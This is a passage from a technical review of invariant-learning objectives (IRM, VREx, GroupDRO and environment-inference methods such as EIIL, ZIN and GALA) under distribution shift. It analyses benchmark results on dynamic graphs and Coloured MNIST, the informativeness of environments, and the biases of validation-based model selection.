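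|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.4 (0.8) | 48.4 (0.1) | 48.7 (0.7) | 48.7 (0.6) | 50.3 (0.8) | 53.0 (0.8) |
| 16 | 49.8 (1.0) | 50.2 (0.7) | 49.2 (0.3) | 49.7 (0.3) | 51.4 (0.3) | 54.3 (0.2) |
| 17 | 42.4 (0.6) | 42.4 (0.3) | 42.6 (0.4) | 42.8 (0.4) | 44.7 (0.1) | 45.9 (0.5) |

The objectives stay within about half a point of ERM in every year. DIDA beats ERM by about 2 points and DyCIL by 3.5 to 4.6. These gains are much smaller than those on the artificial data, but probably closer to what a user could expect. The tests on familiar links above also involve later snapshots, and in those tests the objectives barely improved on ERM except on the course data.

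### Random environments

According to the appendix to *Dynamic Graph Neural Networks Under Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, the DIDA experiments ran the three baselines with DySAT as the network and split the examples into environments at random, because no method knew the field of each link. Yuan and colleagues also regard environment labels as unavailable on dynamic graphs, so their baselines probably used random environments too.

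Comparing such environments, like comparing random splits of a dataset, does not show which patterns are shortcuts. Theory therefore predicts the ties with ERM, which would have occurred even if the objectives worked perfectly with good environments.

This also makes the gains on the course data harder to attribute to invariance. If the environments there were random, GroupDRO's lead of almost 8 points must have another cause, such as better tuning or a poorly trained ERM baseline.

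The experimenters could have treated the training years as environments. In the data with artificial features, the share of real future links in the sample varies over those years by up to about five percentage points either side of p̄. The environments could therefore have differed by up to about ten points, twice the difference IRMv1 needed to beat chance on Coloured MNIST, although the two problems differ in many other ways.

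### Penalty or architecture?

DIDA, EAGLE, EvoGOOD and DyCIL all include a variance penalty, but their success doesn't by itself vindicate VREx, because other parts of the methods could explain it. Yuan and colleagues tested EAGLE without the penalty, and the full method did better on every dataset, though they give the results only as a chart. Removing the generator or choosing the stable channels at random also reduced the scores. The penalty therefore contributes something, but it needs the other parts to supply useful exchanges.

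The weights given to the penalty suggest that its contribution varies. DIDA used λ = 0.01 on the co-author and Yelp data and 0.1 on the artificial data. In the invented example above, λ = 0.01 would add only 0.0003 to the loss. DyCIL used a weight of 1 on the co-author data but 0.001 on Aminer and Temporal-Motif, so its lead of more than 30 points on Temporal-Motif probably comes mainly from its architecture. A small weight can still matter, since DIDA's scores fell on most datasets when λ was too low or too high.

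None of these ablations adds a variance penalty with informative environments to ordinary DySAT. The results therefore support the combination of architecture, exchanges and penalty, but provide little evidence about VREx as a general method.

### One set of baseline scores

Sun and colleagues, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, report the same scores for IRM, VREx and GroupDRO as Yuan and colleagues, to two decimal places, on every link-prediction test they share. The three papers therefore amount to one experiment, with no independent replication. Sun and colleagues' paper also extends the EAGLE paper and was written by several of the same researchers. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues still described invariant learning on dynamic graphs as under-explored. All the comparisons here come from papers that propose a new method.

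EAGLE's own results have better support. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, who work at other institutions, got scores within 0.4 points of the original in every shifted test they repeated. In their tests, the Invariant Link Selector scored higher than EAGLE on the real networks with unfamiliar links, with 85.3 against 84.2 on the co-author network and 86.0 against 83.0 on the course data. With the artificial features, it scored 2 to 4 points lower than EAGLE, as one would expect if informative shortcuts can pass through the bottleneck.

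The scores of other baselines depend heavily on who runs them. SILD, a method that looks for stable patterns in the frequencies at which a graph changes, scored 85.9 on the strongest artificial shift in Sun and colleagues' paper but 78.0 in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues'. This gap of about 8 points is as large as any lead over ERM that the three objectives achieved on dynamic graphs. Tuning may also favour the new methods. Yuan and colleagues write that they follow the tradition of reporting the best performance across settings, whereas the DIDA experiments used validation data to choose settings. Poor tuning of the baselines could explain a lead of a few points, such as those on Aminer, but probably not all of a lead of 20 or 30.

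## Do environment labels and validation data carry enough information?

The random environments in the dynamic-graph experiments had no systematic differences for IRM, VREx and GroupDRO to use. More sensible environments, such as years or molecule sizes, can also carry too little information, as can the validation data used to choose a penalty weight or training checkpoint. Either problem could keep gains over ERM small even if the objectives are sound.

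### Environments that barely differ

When the colour rule was wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, VREx preferred the digit rule once β exceeded 40. Now suppose that the colour rule is wrong 10% and 11% of the time, while the digit rule is still wrong 25% of the time in both. The variance of the colour rule's risks is only 0.000025, so VREx prefers the digit rule only if β exceeds

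(0.25 − 0.105) / 0.000025 = 5,800

The IRMv1 penalty shrinks similarly. In the two-bit problem, the penalty weight needed for the digit rule to beat the colour rule rises from about 25 to about 3,000. GroupDRO has no penalty weight to increase, and it selects the colour rule in both cases.

A larger penalty weight would be enough if the training data revealed the exact error rates. With 1,000 examples per environment, however, the standard error of the digit rule's measured rate is

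√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

which is more than the one-point difference that distinguishes the colour rule. Sampling error alone gives the digit rule's measured risks an average variance of about 0.000094. The colour rule's average is about 0.000072, even though this includes the real difference. On average, a stronger penalty would therefore push the model towards colour. The two averages become equal at about 1,900 examples per environment, and a reliable choice needs many more. With the original ten-point gap, 1,000 examples are plenty.

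IRM did not fully reach invariance even on Coloured MNIST, though it came closer than ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected sampling error, as having too few examples with extreme predictions makes small differences between environments hard to estimate with any method. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that invariant learning's performance depends strongly on how much the training environments differ.

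In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) simulated two periods with a spurious feature that predicted the label correctly 99.9% of the time in the first. IRM's accuracy in the hardest test was 75.7% when the feature was correct 70% of the time in the second period, but 65.3% when it was correct 90% of the time. The smaller difference between periods only partly explains this drop, because the feature also became more predictive overall, and ERM's accuracy fell from 25.8% to 7.6%.

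### Time windows, node degrees and molecule sizes

Suppose a shortcut's error rate rises by one point a year. Its average error rate then differs by only one point between two three-year windows that share two years, and by three points between two adjacent windows with no overlap. A long record helps, since the first and last of nine overlapping windows differ by eight points. But if the shortcut works equally well throughout the training years and fails afterwards, no choice of windows will reveal it.

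Windows can also hide differences within them. A shortcut that is wrong 10% of the time in winter and 20% in summer is wrong about 15% of the time in every full year. Environments based on seasons would reveal the difference, but whoever chose them would need to suspect a seasonal effect. The Wild-Time experiments with different windows also showed that no single window suits every dataset.

Grouping by node degree (the number of links) or molecule size helps only if the shortcut's relationship with the label differs between the groups. The groups can also differ in difficulty. If neighbours' features carry independent noise, an average over two neighbours has ten times the noise variance of an average over 20. A model that uses the right features may therefore have a higher risk on poorly connected nodes. VREx penalises this difference in risk, but not the use of a shortcut that is equally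 reliable in both groups.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) report results consistent with this in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. They tested two drug datasets with a shift in molecule size, and film-review sentences with a shift in the average number of links per word. IRM and VREx stayed within 1.2 points of ERM on all three, and every gap was smaller than ERM's standard deviation. IRM's five-point gain on sentences in GOOD came from a concept split, where the relationship between length and label did vary.

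### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If the available labels are poor or missing, an algorithm can try to find better environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces a method for this called EIIL. It first trains a reference model, usually with ERM, and freezes it. It then divides the training examples into the two environments that make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible. Finally, it trains a new model on those environments with IRM or GroupDRO.

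If the reference model uses only colour, the most informative division puts the examples where colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The colour rule is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while the digit rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. Training with any of the three objectives would select the digit rule.

On Coloured MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% in the test environment without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original labels and 13.8% for ERM. (The lead over IRM is within the noise.) On two datasets with known groups, Creager and colleagues combined EIIL with GroupDRO. These are the accuracies in the worst group:

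| Dataset | ERM | EIIL with GroupDRO | GroupDRO with the true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

EIIL recovered most of GroupDRO's gain, but it still used group labels on CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, probably because ERM learns the background first.

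EIIL depends on its reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label. When more than 20% of labels were wrong, ERM relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. When less than 10% were wrong, ERM relied on shape and did well, but EIIL failed. It built environments in which shape looked unreliable, so the final model learned to ignore shape.

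### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin and colleagues show that this failure is not specific to EIIL. In their example, two signals predict a label. In the pooled data, X₁ is right 75% of the time and X₂ is right 85% of the time. At least two histories could have produced these data:

| History | X₁ right, environments 1 and 2 | X₂ right, environments 1 and 2 | Invariant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
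| First | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | X₁ |
| Second | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | X₂ |

When each environment contributes the same number of examples, both histories give the same pooled distribution. X₁ and X₂ are both right in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ is right in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must treat the two histories alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data have this ambiguity whenever spurious features are present, and that more data of the same kind cannot resolve it.

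They also tested this on images. The first history is ordinary Coloured MNIST. For the second, they made a version in which colour is the invariant signal and shape the spurious one. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM with only the invariant signal | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

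Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did reasonably well on both. EIIL's success on the original therefore depends on assuming that the stronger signal is spurious.

### What a date or a location can add

Lin and colleagues' remedy is extra information Z about each example, such as its date or location. Their method, ZIN, learns a function of Z that assigns the examples to environments. Its penalty is

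Σₖ [ risk of the shared classifier in environment k − risk of a classifier trained only for environment k ]

The model tries to make this small, while the assignment tries to make it large. Two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features, given some further assumptions, and Lin and colleagues prove that both are also necessary:

- No division based on Z may change the relation between the invariant features and the label.
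- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z must change its relation to the label.

The label itself would be a bad choice of Z, because if one environment contained only cows and the other only camels, even the animal's shape would seem to relate differently to the label in each. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign examples to environments freely, including by label.

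In the simulated data with two periods, ZIN received each example's date but not its period label. The spurious feature predicted the label correctly 99.9% of the time in the first period and 70% in the second, while the invariant feature did so 90% of the time. Accuracy in the hardest test was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM with the true periods, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. But a date meets the first condition only if the invariant relation does not drift. The condition fails in the earlier example, where the coefficient rose from 1.0 to 1.4, because the date carries information about the label that x does not.

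Lin and colleagues also predicted house prices relative to other houses from the same year. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on houses from the following 50 years. IRM and GroupDRO used ten-year windows as environments, while ZIN learned its own environments from the year of construction. The mean squared errors were 0.476 for ERM, 0.446 for IRM, 0.689 for GroupDRO and 0.334 for ZIN. This suggests that fixed windows can discard useful information in the dates, although ZIN's different penalty may explain part of its lead.

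The amount of extra information also affects performance. On celebrity faces, where gender was a spurious clue to whether a person was smiling, ERM's worst-case score was 47.6%. ZIN only matched that with one extra attribute, but scored 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%.

### The same limit on graphs

Chen and colleagues extend the impossibility result to graphs made of an invariant subgraph and a spurious one. Suppose predictions from the invariant subgraph are wrong 20% of the time in both environments, while predictions from the spurious subgraph are wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Pooling the environments in equal proportions gives both subgraphs a 20% error rate, so their relation to the label can't be used to distinguish them.

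Creating new environments can weaken the link between the invariant part of a graph and the label. Some methods recombine parts of different training graphs and keep the label of the part they consider invariant. If a method mistakes the spurious part for the invariant one, it keeps the spurious part with its label and replaces the invariant part at random. In Chen and colleagues' example, the invariant part then predicts the wrong label in 50% of the new graphs, up from 25%, while the spurious part still does so in only 15%.

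The GALA paper proposes two assumptions that would make the problem solvable. Each spurious subgraph's relation to the label must vary between at least two training environments, and the invariant and spurious parts must never be equally predictive. GALA trains an assistant model with ERM and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for subgraphs that are similar within each class across the two sets.

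The second assumption does not seem to resolve Lin and colleagues' example, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. X₂ is the stronger signal in every environment of both histories, so both satisfy the assumption and still produce the same pooled data. The theorem for GALA also assumes that the assistant's mistakes separate the spurious subgraphs properly, and the result probably depends heavily on this assumption.

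The experiments are more encouraging. These are the accuracies on artificial two-part graphs, where the column headings give the strength of the invariant and the spurious link:

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| IRM | 78.3 | 75.1 | 50.8 | 41.3 |
| VREx | 77.7 | 75.0 | 49.5 | 41.7 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

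GALA's lead is largest where the spurious link is stronger. On digits converted to graphs, it scored 68.9%, against 21.6% for ERM. Its gains on six drug datasets were much smaller, between 0.8 and 3.8 points. Inferred environments therefore seem to help most when there is a strong, simple shortcut.

### Learning which environments to create

In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) point out that identifying spurious features requires good environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which features are spurious. Their method starts from a family of transformations, such as recolouring digits with a chosen error rate, and learns during training how often to use each one. It works with IRM, VREx or GroupDRO.

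On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 66.8% with the usual colour error rates of 10% and 20%, and 72.2% with rates of 20% and 80%. The adaptive version scored 72.3%. So IRM can do noticeably better when the environments are more informative. But with equal amounts of data at 20% and 80%, colour has no overall correlation with the label, so ERM would have no reason to use it either.

The other results are harder to attribute to better environments. On rotated digits, the adaptive version scored 94.2% compared with 65.8% for IRM, but IRM trained at only two angles, while the adaptive version could use all five, including the test angles. On Waterbirds with a small network, the adaptive method raised VREx's worst-group accuracy from 74% to 78% but left GroupDRO's at 78%.

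Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still specify the transformations. This is easy for colours and angles, but it is much harder to specify how to turn a 2012 citation network into a realistic 2018 one without already knowing what will change.

### Validation data that contain the shortcut

Even with good environments, a researcher has to choose a penalty weight, a learning rate and a checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is itself a learning problem, which requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to make the choice. Researchers usually hold out some examples from each training environment and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them, which assumes that the test data will be similar to those examples.

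Gagnon-Audet and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with the synthetic tests in WOODS. In the frequency task, each signal combines a low and a high frequency. The high frequency matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. The low frequency matches it 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments but only 10% in the test. In the other two tasks, a model watches a video of four coloured digits and predicts whether the sum of the current digit and the previous one is odd or even. Colour is a shortcut with the same three rates, which vary either between videos or between frames. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

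| Data used to choose the model | Method | Frequencies | Colour link varies by video | Colour link varies by frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Training environments | IRM | 10.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Training environments | VREx | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Training environments | GroupDRO | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Test environment | ERM | 12.1 | 30.3 | 28.6 |
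| Test environment | IRM | 58.8 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Test environment | VREx | 63.7 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Test environment | GroupDRO | 21.5 | 33.5 | 24.8 |

With validation on the training environments, every method scores about 10%, as would a model that relied entirely on the shortcut. The held-out examples contain the same shortcut as the training examples, so a model that uses it is right on 85% of them, while the ideal model is right on only 75%. Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy therefore rules out the ideal model.

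A search over settings almost always includes a model that uses the shortcut. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues drew 20 random configurations per search, with penalty weights for IRM and VREx spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000. A third of such weights are below 10, which is too weak to remove colour in the two-bit problem. The chance that all 20 weights in a search are above 10 is about 0.03%. Choosing among checkpoints adds to the bias, because networks tend to learn simple shortcuts early in training.

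Choosing models on the test environment shows that the frequency searches had produced better ones. The video results are less impressive because they are about 50%, the same as guessing. IRM and VREx seem to have stopped relying on colour in the video data without learning to add the digits.

Selection on the test environment can show whether an objective can work at all, but a user cannot do it because it requires labelled examples from conditions that the model has not yet encountered. Anyone who had those examples could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allow only one test score per configuration, at the end of training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test environments, because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them at once.

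On the real WOODS datasets with unfamiliar environments, though, ERM kept its average lead even with this kind of selection.

### Holding out a later period or another environment

A more realistic option is to validate on a whole environment that the model did not train on. With *leave-one-domain-out* validation, each training environment takes a turn as the validation set, and the final model then trains on all of them. This assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from the same source. The first version of DomainBed compared it with the alternatives on Coloured MNIST, averaged over the possible test environments:

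| Data used to choose the model | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worst. Coloured MNIST has three environments, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. The objectives then have no differences between environments to use, and settings chosen this way are a poor guide to how the objectives behave with two environments.

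A separate validation environment avoids this problem only if the spurious correlation is weak enough there. If a digit rule is wrong 25% of the time, validation selects it over the colour rule only when colour is wrong more than 25% of the time in the validation environment. At 20%, validation still selects the colour rule. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a validation environment with a level of spurious correlation between those of the training and test environments. Researchers can do this when they create the correlation themselves, but it is hard to arrange with real data.

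The same limit applies to a held-out later period. If a shortcut's error rate rises from 10% to 19% over ten training years and reaches 20% in the eleventh, validation on the eleventh year still favours it over the digit rule. A later period can reveal a change that has already begun and whether a trend has continued so far, but not whether the trend will continue. A period with few examples also gives a noisy measurement. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is again about 1.4 points, which is too large to choose reliably between methods that differ by less than a point.

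In-distribution validation can be a better guide than validation on shifted data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that it usually was when models were tested on new combinations of familiar attributes. However, the shifted validation set contained only one held-out combination, which may not have represented the others well. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that in-distribution validation missed the best setting for at least one shifted test set in five of six searches, though often by a small margin.

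The choice of validation data may matter more as datasets grow. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) varied the size of neural networks and of their training sets. With more training data, larger networks brought clear gains on in-distribution data but only limited gains under shift, so the choice of network increasingly depended on whether the validation data was in-distribution or shifted. In these experiments, the difference began to affect model selection at around a million training examples.
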